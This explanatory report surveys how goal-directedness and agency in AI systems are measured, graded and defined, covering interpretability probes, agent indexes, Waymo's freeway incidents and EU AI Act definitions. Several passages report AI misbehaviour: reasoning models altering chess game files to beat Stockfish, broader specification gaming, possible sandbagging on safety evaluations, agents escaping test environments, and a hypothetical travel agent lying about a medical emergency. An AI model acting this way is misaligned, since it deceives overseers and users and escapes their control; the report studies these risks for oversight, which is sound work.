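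A model can also seem goal-directed on one measure and not on another. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) counted how often models playing the board game Risk mentioned the final objective in their written plans. Gemini did so in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) instead tested whether people and models stick to a goal when a better one is available, and on this measure Claude seemed more goal-directed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, too rarely to calculate how strongly it preferred its current goal.

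### Training a classifier on a network's activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for goal-directedness inside the network. They produce three kinds of policies for small decision problems: random policies, policies that are close to the best for rewards spread over every step, and policies that are close to the best for "sparse" rewards, which are given at only a few steps. Earning sparse rewards usually requires looking further ahead.

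Xu and Rivera define a policy's goal-directedness as how many times more likely a more goal-directed method is to produce it than a less goal-directed one. This is hard to calculate directly, so they train a classifier to guess which of two equally common methods produced a policy. If the classifier gives an 80% probability to the more goal-directed method, the policy scores 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. In problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same state. High-scoring policies did this less often and could reach more states.

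Xu and Rivera used a looser version of the idea for language models. They trained copies of the model Llama-2-7B on math problems. For the "dense" copies, every token (a word or part of a word) counted toward the training score, while for the "sparse" copies only one or ten tokens did. The classifier learned to tell dense from sparse copies by their activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it runs. They then tested it on copies trained on a different collection of math problems. It correctly ranked the one-token copies as most sparse, then the ten-token copies, then the dense ones. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy of over 70% for dense training and describe the evidence as preliminary.

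The experiment shows that the training method leaves a trace that a classifier can recognize on new data, but not that the trace is related to goals. All the copies learned to predict the text of math solutions, and counting fewer tokens doesn't obviously make a model plan further ahead.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that such classifiers learn from chosen examples of goal-directed systems, without an exact criterion for having a goal. The experimenter decides which systems are labeled goal-directed, so if sparse training doesn't produce goals, even a perfect classifier detects only sparse training. The test also doesn't cover networks that do the same job with very different weights, because all of Xu and Rivera's copies came from the same original model.

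The objection about labels would be weaker if the classifier's scores predicted some independent behavior, such as how persistently a model measures blocks. Xu and Rivera made a similar comparison in their small decision problems, where high scores were associated with features that earlier work had linked to seeking power. They did not make this comparison for language models.

### Combining behavior with internal evidence

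Arghal and colleagues asked whether a model that makes a wrong move might be acting sensibly on a wrong belief. They had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate fully visible grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with different numbers of walls. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more crowded, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

The model also tended to move toward objects that only looked useful. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

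Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the map as the model represented it. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It placed the model and its goal in roughly the right areas but was poor at finding walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches could be chance, since there are only four possible moves, but they suggest that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

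Plans were harder to recover. A probe trained on activations recorded just before the model answered predicted its next move 66.5% of the time. The best result for five moves in a row was only 7.3%, though chance would give 0.1%. Changing the activations in a single layer did not change the model's moves. The activations therefore contained information that fits the behavior, but the experiments did not show that the model used it.

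In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence in a narrower setting. They gave the programming model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a written list of two to four operations to implement, such as checking a list for palindromes. They looked for an internal state that appears before the model starts an operation, works in different programming languages, and lasts until the operation is done.

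The researchers found this state in the output of 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier parts of the text. They could translate it into a correct description of the next operation about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line, and over 90% of the time three tokens before the operation began. When they copied the state into a half-written program in another language, the model carried out the same operation with different code in up to 96% of cases. These figures are somewhat high because an AI judge counted partial matches as successes.

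The model seems to work out this state repeatedly by rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code so far. It doesn't carry the state forward from token to token. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 attention heads read in the instructions, the model switched to the substituted operation about 94% of the time.

Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that this state counts as a goal if an agent only has to be able to look up its intention when needed, but not if it has to hold the intention continuously. They also found that models of this size do not reliably persist when they meet obstacles, and persistence is one of the classic signs of a goal. Their method can reveal which item on a user's list comes next, but someone overseeing an AI travel agent is more worried about goals the user didn't list.

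### A proposal based on active inference

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose another way to describe agency, based on a theory from neurobiology called active inference. In this theory, an agent chooses actions that reduce its uncertainty and bring about the observations it prefers. They require an agent to act on its own beliefs and desires, to choose rationally given those beliefs, and to behave in ways that its beliefs and desires can explain. An active inference model represents beliefs and preferences as numbers that an observer can read.

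They measure agency by "empowerment", roughly how much control an agent's actions give it over what it observes next. If each action leads to a different, predictable observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. Their example is a simulated maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can go left, go right or look at a cue that shows where the cheese is. Before it sees the cue, going left and going right have the same expected results, so it has two distinguishable actions and 1 bit of empowerment. After it sees the cue, all three actions have different expected results, so it has log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If it goes left or right without looking at the cue first, it is trapped and has 0 bits.

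Wilson and colleagues propose matching controls to these levels, with physical barriers for systems at level zero and social or normative influence for those at the top. They set the agent's beliefs by hand and did not test any language models, whose beliefs and preferences nobody can observe directly.

The levels also describe situations better than systems, since the same agent can have 0, 1 or 1.585 bits of empowerment within one short game. Wilson and colleagues point out that the result depends on how an observer divides up the observations. In a standard version of the maze that distinguishes 24 observations, empowerment is at its maximum from the start. If the measure counts only actions the agent would actually choose, an agent that reliably goes for the cheese always scores zero. A thermostat has 1 bit, as much as the agent at the start of the maze, if the room predictably warms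 when the heater is on and cools when it is off.

### What a regulator could do with a score

Scores like Everitt's could help a regulator compare versions of the same model. A developer could run a fixed set of tests on each version and explain any large change. *GDM paper* suggests that the scores could also reveal when an evaluation has underestimated a model. If a model that usually makes full use of its abilities does much worse on a safety evaluation than those separate abilities predict, the testers may have failed to elicit its full performance, or it may be underperforming on purpose. However, this works only for tasks that testers can divide into parts, with an overall result they can calculate from those parts, which excludes tasks such as rearranging a trip around other people's calendars.

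A low score would not show that a system is safe or that it is lazy. Suppose the travel agent could get a car during the taxi strike by falsely claiming a medical emergency. If the evaluator counts persuasive lying among the agent's abilities, the agent can score 1 by lying. It scores below 1 if it achieves less than it could, whether because it refuses to lie or because it doesn't bother to check the train times. Everitt and colleagues recognize that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, in which the goal does not justify every means. They measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so the score doesn't measure other goals that the model acquired in training.

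As with MEG, a simple solver can score high. A short program that measures every block a hundred times and stacks the two tallest would score about 1, so an oversight threshold of 0.9 would cover the program and might exempt GPT-4.

A developer could easily evade any threshold by adding a sentence to the test prompt that discourages the behavior being tested, then deleting it before release. A rule would therefore have to specify the prompt and tools as well as the tasks, and require a new test when any of them changed. A short test could still miss goal drift, which *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time.

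To defend a threshold, a regulator would need evidence that systems above it cause more harm than equally capable systems below it, on tasks like those they will do in practice. None of these studies provides that evidence. In the meantime, separate figures for what an agent attempts and what it achieves, like those of Shayegani and colleagues, would be more useful than a single score, because an agent that attempts something harmful and fails may succeed after its developer's next upgrade.

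## The range of actions open to deployed systems

A regulator could require oversight of a system's goals whenever the system can choose among open-ended actions, instead of scoring the goals themselves. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so its designers can work out in advance the worst that either action could do and guard against it. Nobody can list everything an AI travel agent with a browser and a payment card might do, so people have to rely on knowing what it will try to achieve.

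The criterion is also easy to apply. An inspector can determine most of a system's action range from its tools and permissions before anyone runs it, without choosing the variables and candidate objectives that a goal-directedness score depends on. The Scientist AI paper lists the action range, which it calls affordances, as one of three components of agency.

A system's open-endedness depends on the variety of effects it can bring about, and counting its actions is a poor way to measure that. If a chess engine has 30 legal moves on each turn, a game of 40 turns gives it 30⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 1 followed by 59 zeros, even before counting its opponent's replies, but all of them are games of chess. An agent that works through a web browser has only a few basic actions, such as clicking, typing and moving between pages, and it can empty a bank account or delete a company's records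 in a few dozen clicks.

### Schemes for grading agents

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define an agent and instead list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person intervening.
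- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

To write a literature review with a search engine, a person has to type the queries, open the papers, follow up the references and write the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, but its user no longer decides which papers are relevant.

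Of the properties Chan and colleagues list, underspecification comes closest to open-ended action, because a system given a goal but no method has to choose the method itself. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but their actions affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues therefore call these robots autonomous but do not call them agents.

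OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) also treats agency as a matter of degree. It grades a system by how complex its goals and surroundings are, how well it adapts, and how little direct supervision it needs. In a talk about the paper, OpenAI illustrated the last criterion by comparing an ordinary car, which needs a driver's hands on the wheel, with a substantially more agentic one that can drive itself along a highway. Grading by supervision has the same drawback as the Singapore Consensus definition, because a travel agent would score lower simply because its user approves every step.

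*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) has the most detailed scales, which grade autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality from 0 to 5. The autonomy scale adapts one that engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. A system that only observes scores 0. Any other system in effect gets 1, 2 or 3 points for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, plus 0 if its environment is simulated, 1 if people have to carry out its suggestions, or 2 if it acts on the physical world directly.

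Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These ratings take some judgment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 1 for efficacy because the rules of Go limit it to affecting the outcome of a game, but its complete mastery of the simulated board could count as comprehensive impact and earn it a 3.

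The four scales are useful for different decisions. A system's autonomy helps determine how closely people should monitor it, and its efficacy helps determine how strict its safety requirements should be. Generality helps determine whether rules for a single industry are enough. Goal complexity is the most relevant to whether people should oversee a system's outputs or its goals. If a system only summarizes documents, people can compare its summaries with human ones. But if a system balances many subgoals over a long plan, people may be unable to judge the results directly and may need to examine its internal reasoning.

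A wide action range makes complex goals easier to pursue, so the scales are not independent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, and they see a case for reassessing each deployment regularly. A developer who gives a travel assistant a payment card changes its profile without retraining the model. A rating therefore has to apply to a product with a particular set of tools, and it goes out of date when the tools change.

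### A chess engine and a language model with a computer

A chess engine can only return legal moves, so a programmer who tells it to win doesn't have to specify that it must win by playing chess. Even a bad tendency, such as the excessive caution of Leela's network, can only produce weak moves. But a language model that has the same aim and can use a computer may also be able to win by editing the file that stores the board.

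*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested AI models for specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of an objective in a way its author did not intend. The models played against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, in games they were losing. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, altered the game's state or files in a substantial fraction of trials. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar workarounds only after an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed.

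Someone who checked only the final result could have recorded a win. The objective was harmless when the system could only make chess moves, but became a problem when it could do other things. The parcel company's lateness target became harmful through a similar change, once its program could drop stops as well as reorder them.

The rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because the experiment put honest play in conflict with winning. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* makes this point when explaining why its own tests avoid such a conflict. A model that cheats when it cannot otherwise win might play fairly against a weaker opponent.

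The behavior extends beyond chess and the models of 2025. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in models from all the frontier AI companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning and longer reasoning both increased it substantially. Standard countermeasures applied when the models were used reduced it but did not eliminate it. In most of the test environments, however, at least one model exploited loopholes at a low rate. A wide range of actions therefore makes this kind of cheating possible but not inevitable, and two agents with identical tools can need different amounts of oversight. The study could not establish whether the models exploited loopholes because training had rewarded it or because of the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

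The simplest way to stop a language model from cheating at chess by altering the board is to keep the board on another machine that accepts only legal moves. The model then has the same range of actions as a chess engine and can't alter the board, whatever its goals are. This is much easier than investigating those goals. It works because the experimenter can list every action a chess player needs. An AI travel agent restricted to a short list of actions would be safer but much less useful, because it needs to handle unexpected problems, such as finding a train when the taxi cancels.

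Restrictions can also fail. In 2026, developers disclosed cases in which agents had got out of their test environments and into other systems.

### What surveys of deployed agents found

If open-ended action is a reason for closer oversight, it matters how much oversight such products already get. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) used a version of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to choose systems for a public survey. Developers disclosed a formal safety policy for only 19.4% of the systems and reported external safety evaluations for fewer than 10%.

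A later edition, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covers fewer products in more detail. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify as agentic, a product had to meet four conditions:

- It can do most of a task alone, though it may ask for critical decisions.
- It can reliably make at least three tool calls in pursuit of a general request, without step-by-step instructions.
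- It can choose its tools and change things on a computer.
- It can handle incomplete instructions and adapt to new tasks.

These conditions are close to a working test for open-ended action. They exclude thermostats, route planners and chess engines. A separate condition limited the Index to general-purpose products, which rules out driverless cars and even an AI agent that only books travel. That limit makes sense for a survey of the products with the broadest impact, but a regulator would have little reason to exclude specialized systems.

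The products differ widely in what they can do. Browser agents click and type on web pages, command-line agents edit files and execute commands, and most business agents update customer records or work through similar connections. Staufer and colleagues found that business agents tend to have a narrower range of actions.

They also graded how independently each product works, on a scale based on the user's role. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user. The five browser agents were at levels 4 and 5. Users of two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene until the agent had finished. Many business agents need a person to set them up but then run at levels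 3 to 5, perhaps starting work whenever an email arrives.

This scale records when a person can step in, not how long an agent works without one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring the complexity of a system's goals by the length of the tasks it can complete, compared with the effort people need for them. Neither working time nor task length is a good guide to harm in a particular case. An AI travel agent can read hotel reviews for an hour without changing anything and then make a nonrefundable payment in a second. Some developers therefore require approval for certain types of action. Four of the 30 products were browser agents or similar systems that asked for confirmation only at risky steps such as logging in or paying.

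The Index found little published evidence about safety. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Of the 240 entries for safety, evaluation and social impact (eight per agent), 135 were empty. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent itself, not just its underlying model.

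Safety information was missing more often for the systems that needed it more. Chat assistants give users the most chances to intervene, and 44% of their safety entries were empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 66% for business agents.

The level of autonomy, or how rarely a person intervenes, should not be the only guide, because a rule based on it alone would treat Comet and HubSpot's Breeze agents alike. Comet works at levels 4 and 5 on websites that other people control, and the Index found no safety evaluation specific to it. Breeze agents can reach level 5 too, but they act mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside the company.

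Staufer and colleagues used public documents and did not test the agents, so an empty entry may mean a developer ran tests and kept the results private. They gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The systems in the two editions were also chosen differently, so comparing their figures can't show whether disclosure improved.

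Most of the products run on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which could make oversight easier because an investigation of one model's tendencies would be relevant to many products. The investigation would not cover what happens when a business gives that model its own tools and instructions, and often neither the model's developer nor the business can inspect the other's part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes one way to pass on such information, an "autonomy certificate" that an independent body would issue to a developer to inform other developers and agents about how the developer's agent behaves.

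### Navigation apps and residential streets

A navigation app can do little more than display roads, so a criterion based on range of actions exempts it. But many people follow its advice at once, which can slow all of them down, as in Braess's paradox. Even when the drivers benefit, other people may be worse off.

Suppose 1,500 drivers an hour use a crowded main road, and a residential street would save each of them two minutes. The app sends 300 of them that way, saving them a total of ten hours of driving in every hour of heavy traffic. A car now passes the homes on that street every 12 seconds.

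The grading schemes give the navigation app different ratings. On Chan and colleagues' list, it has little agency apart from its goal-directedness, because its designers specify how it finds a route, it doesn't plan beyond the trip, and a driver decides whether to follow each recommendation. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, it could score 3, as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, if its effect on traffic is large and lasting enough to count as intermediate impact. They note that deploying a system in a service with hundreds of millions of users can greatly increase its efficacy.

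Having a person approve each action doesn't prevent this kind of harm. Each of the 300 drivers accepts one route, but none of them sees or approves the combined traffic. A city would have to measure the combined effect, ideally by having the app stop recommending the street in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the car counts. Comparing counts from before and after the app became popular would not be enough, because local drivers also use side streets when the main road gets worse.

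Investigating the app for hidden goals would add nothing, because its written objective is driving time, which visibly leaves out the residents. If the developer added a three-minute penalty for using the street, a shortcut that saves two minutes would no longer be worth taking. The size of the penalty is a political question about whose time and quiet matter more, and the city can discuss it openly with the company. The app needs oversight of its effects and its written objective, even though its range of actions is tiny.

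### Driverless cars and closed freeway lanes

A driverless car combines a route planner with a driving policy that decides how to steer, accelerate and brake. This is a narrow range of actions, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's cars only a 2 for generality. They give the cars a 4 for efficacy, the highest of the four systems they rate, because a car acts directly on the physical world and its mistakes can be irreversible.

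On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two incidents the department singled out. On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame that was under construction. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

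Waymo explained incidents similar to the one on Interstate 280 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The company wrote that earlier in the year its cars had entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognize the zone. Neither cause implies that a car was so determined to reach its destination that it ignored the police.

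These two faults call for different kinds of oversight. A car that doesn't recognize a construction zone has misperceived its surroundings, while one that knowingly enters the zone to avoid something else is weighing dangers in a way its developers did not want, which is closer to having the wrong objective. Because of the wording "and/or", we can't tell how often each fault occurred. Engineers could separate them in a simulator by telling the car exactly where the construction zone is and placing a hazard in the open lane. If the car still drove between the cones, its priorities would be the cause.

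Better maps could prevent some of the incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. Planned closures can be added to the map so that the route planner avoids them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Once a car is next to the cones, its driving policy has to weigh them against whatever is happening in the other lanes.

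Waymo's remedy in June included new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them a more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also changed how it identified planned closures. By June 29, the software was on every affected car that could operate without a driver. Yet Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

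Something similar may have happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a recall of Waymo's cars, which had stopped for buses but moved off again before the buses turned off their stop signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator is now investigating whether the update meant to fix this failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. If a developer adds a penalty to a route planner, anyone can calculate which routes will change. But a developer who changes a driving policy has to test it in many situations to find out whether the change worked, and may still miss the situations that matter.

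A driverless car can fail for reasons unrelated to its priorities. Waymo issued a second recall in November after a collision at an intersection. The car had been following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. The reported facts are at least as consistent with the car losing track of the instruction as with disregarding it.

California protected road workers at once by removing freeways from the action range of Waymo's driverless cars, without waiting to find out which fault had caused the freeway incidents. Waymo's interim remedy for its own recall imposes the same restriction. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the company must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before they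 return. This requirement is oversight of outputs, since the state can judge the evidence without knowing how the cars weigh one danger against another.

The restriction does harm if it moves passengers into more dangerous cars. Waymo says its vehicles have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than cars with human drivers, but that figure covers all its driving with passengers and no human driver, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers near freeway construction. A system with a good overall record can still have a fault that appears only in rare situations.

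Having a short list of controls is not enough to exempt Waymo's cars from oversight of their goals, because Waymo can fix the remaining problem only by finding out how the cars set priorities. The short list does make the investigation smaller. The engineers have to learn how a car weighs cones, police vehicles and delays against one another, but unlike anyone investigating the travel agent, they don't have to consider whether it would lie to a car service or spend someone else's money.

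## Legal definitions based on inference and objectives

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways without deciding whether they were artificial intelligence, because the state's rules cover any driverless vehicle on a public road. A law about AI in general has to define AI first. The definitions governments have most often copied describe a machine that has objectives and infers how to produce its outputs. Although this wording resembles the research on goals, requiring objectives excludes hardly anything, so whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on what counts as inference.

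### From human-defined to implicit objectives

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US Congress used the same phrase in a 2020 statute, now at 15 U.S.C. 9401. In 2023 the OECD replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit", and the EU used the new wording in Article 3(1) of its AI Act.

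| Definition | Objectives | What the system does | Autonomy and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Autonomy varies |
| US statute, 2020 | Human-defined | The same, by perceiving its environment, building models automatically and using them to formulate options | Not mentioned |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Infers how to generate outputs, which now include content | Both vary |
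| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | The same as OECD, 2023 | Autonomy varies, and the system may adapt after deployment |

The OECD (2024) explained the revision in a memorandum meant to keep the definition relevant and technically sound. It sorts objectives into four groups, which can overlap:

- Some are explicit, because a developer encodes them directly. Game-playing programs and planning algorithms are examples.
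- Some are implicit in rules. A car may have a rule to stop at red lights, and the rule serves to prevent accidents without mentioning them.
- Some are implicit in training data, as when a language model learns to produce plausible replies.
- Some are not fully known in advance. A recommender may work out what its users like only as they use it.

"Human-defined" fits the first group well and the second fairly well, since whoever wrote the traffic rule had accidents in mind. It fits the other two badly. A user who asks an AI travel agent to get them to the airport by six defines part of its objective, but training determines how the agent handles what the request leaves unspecified.

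The change probably makes little difference to which systems the definitions cover. An American court could easily find that an AI travel agent works toward human-defined objectives, because people typed the request and chose the training method. But the newer wording can also include objectives that nobody chose, such as those of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues described.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes only one existing entry in the Act's list of definitions, "safety component", and adds two for smaller companies. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows Article 3(1) unchanged.

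### Autonomy and objectives in the EU definition

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has objectives, infers how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and can influence its surroundings through them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

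The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to type in every input is still autonomous enough if no one controls or exactly specifies its output. A route planner meets this requirement although it can only display roads, and a pocket calculator seems to meet it too. In the surveys of deployed agents, autonomy meant how rarely a user could step in, which is a more demanding standard. The Commission refers to this second sense when it advises developers to consider the level of autonomy in designing human oversight.

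Under Article 3(1), a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. The definition therefore covers a driverless car whose policy no longer changes.

The Commission defines an explicit objective as a goal that the developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward, and an implicit objective as one that an observer can deduce from the system's behavior or underlying assumptions. An implicit objective may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

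Dennett's intentional stance also involves deducing goals from behavior. The guidelines don't require that a supposed goal improve predictions, and without that requirement even a lectern can be said to have one. A thermostat has an explicit objective, the temperature set on its dial, and a program that filters a customer list has the objective of finding the right customers. It is hard to think of any working software that the objectives element would exclude.

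The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose. In its example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose is to help a certain department do its work, which also depends on the format of the documents and the instructions given to staff. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar distinction between what a system is for and what it pursues, but their concern was cases where the two conflict. In the Commission's example, by contrast, the objective is a performance target that the developer would endorse.

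The Act's duties depend mainly on the intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The 2026 amendment also uses intended purpose to define a safety function, which a component now has if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law) leaves the provider to determine that purpose. Components meant only for convenience or to optimize performance have no safety function. They can still count as safety components if their failure would endanger someone, so a provider can't escape the rule by describing a dangerous part as a convenience. But this second test depends on what happens when a component fails, and doesn't require anyone to examine what objective it learned.

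### What counts as inference

The Commission calls the ability to infer an indispensable condition for being an AI system. A system in use infers when it produces an output from the input it receives. The Commission reads Article 3(1) broadly enough to also include inference during development, which means deriving a model or an algorithm from data or encoded knowledge.

Two families of techniques make such inference possible. The first is machine learning. The guidelines give as examples a spam filter trained on emails that people have labeled, a system that groups chemical compounds to find new drugs, a language model that learns to predict the next token, and a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error.

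The second family is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which human experts encode facts and rules, and the program draws conclusions by operations such as "sorting, searching, matching, chaining". The guidelines' examples include "search and optimisation methods" and early expert systems for medical diagnosis, in which developers wrote down what doctors knew and a program applied it to a patient's symptoms.

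A system can therefore meet the definition even if none of it is learned. This choice is deliberate and has a reasonable basis, because a diagnosis based on badly written rules can hurt a patient as much as one based on bad data. It also means that the law does not separate AI from other software by whether objectives are learned or written.

### A satellite, a chess program and an average temperature

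A recital of the Act says that the definition should not cover simpler traditional software, or systems based on rules that only people have defined. The Commission turns this into four exclusions:

- The exclusion for mathematical optimization covers systems that speed up or approximate well-established methods.
- Basic data processing covers software that follows fixed instructions, such as a database search for last month's customers or a chart of sales by region.
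- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding approximate solutions quickly.
- Simple prediction covers programs whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The main example of the first is a satellite communication system. Machine learning models predict how much traffic each region will send and help divide power and bandwidth among the transponders. The guidelines exclude this system, although it learns from data, on the grounds that it performs about as well as established methods and that its adjustments improve computing performance without changing how it makes decisions "in an intelligent way".

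Suppose the satellite has 100 units of bandwidth, and a model forecasts demand of 80 units from a city and 40 from the countryside. A written formula divides the bandwidth in proportion to these forecasts, so the city gets about 67 units and the countryside 33. If the model underestimates rural demand, an engineer can find the error by comparing its forecasts with the actual traffic. Leaving this system out seems right because, as in a route planner with learned driving times, a written objective determines how the system uses the model's forecasts.

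Suppose the developer instead trains the whole allocator by reinforcement learning and rewards it for the total traffic it carries. It could learn to neglect rural users because serving them takes more power. The Commission's example doesn't distinguish between these two designs, since it covers both predicting traffic and optimizing the allocation. Its reference to similar performance even suggests that the second allocator would fall outside the definition while it performs no better than the old method, and within it once it performs better.

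The guidelines' example of classical heuristics is a chess program that uses minimax, the same look-ahead method as Shah's first tic-tac-toe program. Chess has too many continuations to follow to the end, so the program stops at some depth and scores the position with a rule that a programmer wrote. The guidelines exclude the program because it doesn't need to learn from data.

A chess engine with a learned scoring rule, like Leela's, would probably count as an AI system. Whether the rule is learned matters somewhat for oversight, since training led Leela's network to favor safe play without anyone programming it to. But both Leela and the minimax program can only make chess moves, and the minimax program plainly searches an encoded representation of its task, which matches the guidelines' description of the second family of AI techniques.

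### Is a shortest-path planner an AI system?

The planner from the four-junction map clearly meets six of the seven elements, and only inference is in doubt. It runs on a machine. It produces a route that no person specified in advance, so it is autonomous enough, and the definition doesn't require it to adapt. Its objective is an explicit cost function, the sum of the driving minutes. Its output is a recommendation, which influences the physical world when a driver follows it.

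Paragraph 39 of the guidelines supports counting the program as an AI system. The map is encoded knowledge, and the program reaches its conclusion by searching, which is one of the operations the Commission lists. The paragraph also explicitly names search and optimization methods. The OECD's memorandum supports the same reading, since it uses planning algorithms as an example of AI systems with explicit objectives.

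Paragraphs 42 to 48, however, support excluding the planner from the definition. The Commission treats long-established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and Dijkstra devised his method in 1956. The planner also follows fixed steps written by a person. If a minimax program is outside the definition, it would be strange to include a planner that does a simpler kind of search.

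The exclusions don't quite fit the planner, though. Paragraph 42 covers systems that improve, accelerate or approximate established optimization methods, and Dijkstra's method is itself an established method. Read literally, the paragraph could exclude a network that speeds up the search but not the search itself. Paragraph 48 covers methods that find approximate solutions, but Dijkstra's method finds the best route on the map. That exclusion would apply more clearly to a faster planner that may return a 60-minute route when the best takes 50.

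The most sensible reading probably excludes an ordinary planner, because that fits the purpose stated in the recital and the chess example. A modern navigation app is harder to classify. If a trained network predicts its driving times, the app resembles the satellite system, or the weather models that the guidelines also exclude, which use machine learning to estimate values for established physics equations. If the app also learns each driver's habits and changes its suggestions to suit them, it looks more like the AI-based recommendation systems that the guidelines describe elsewhere.

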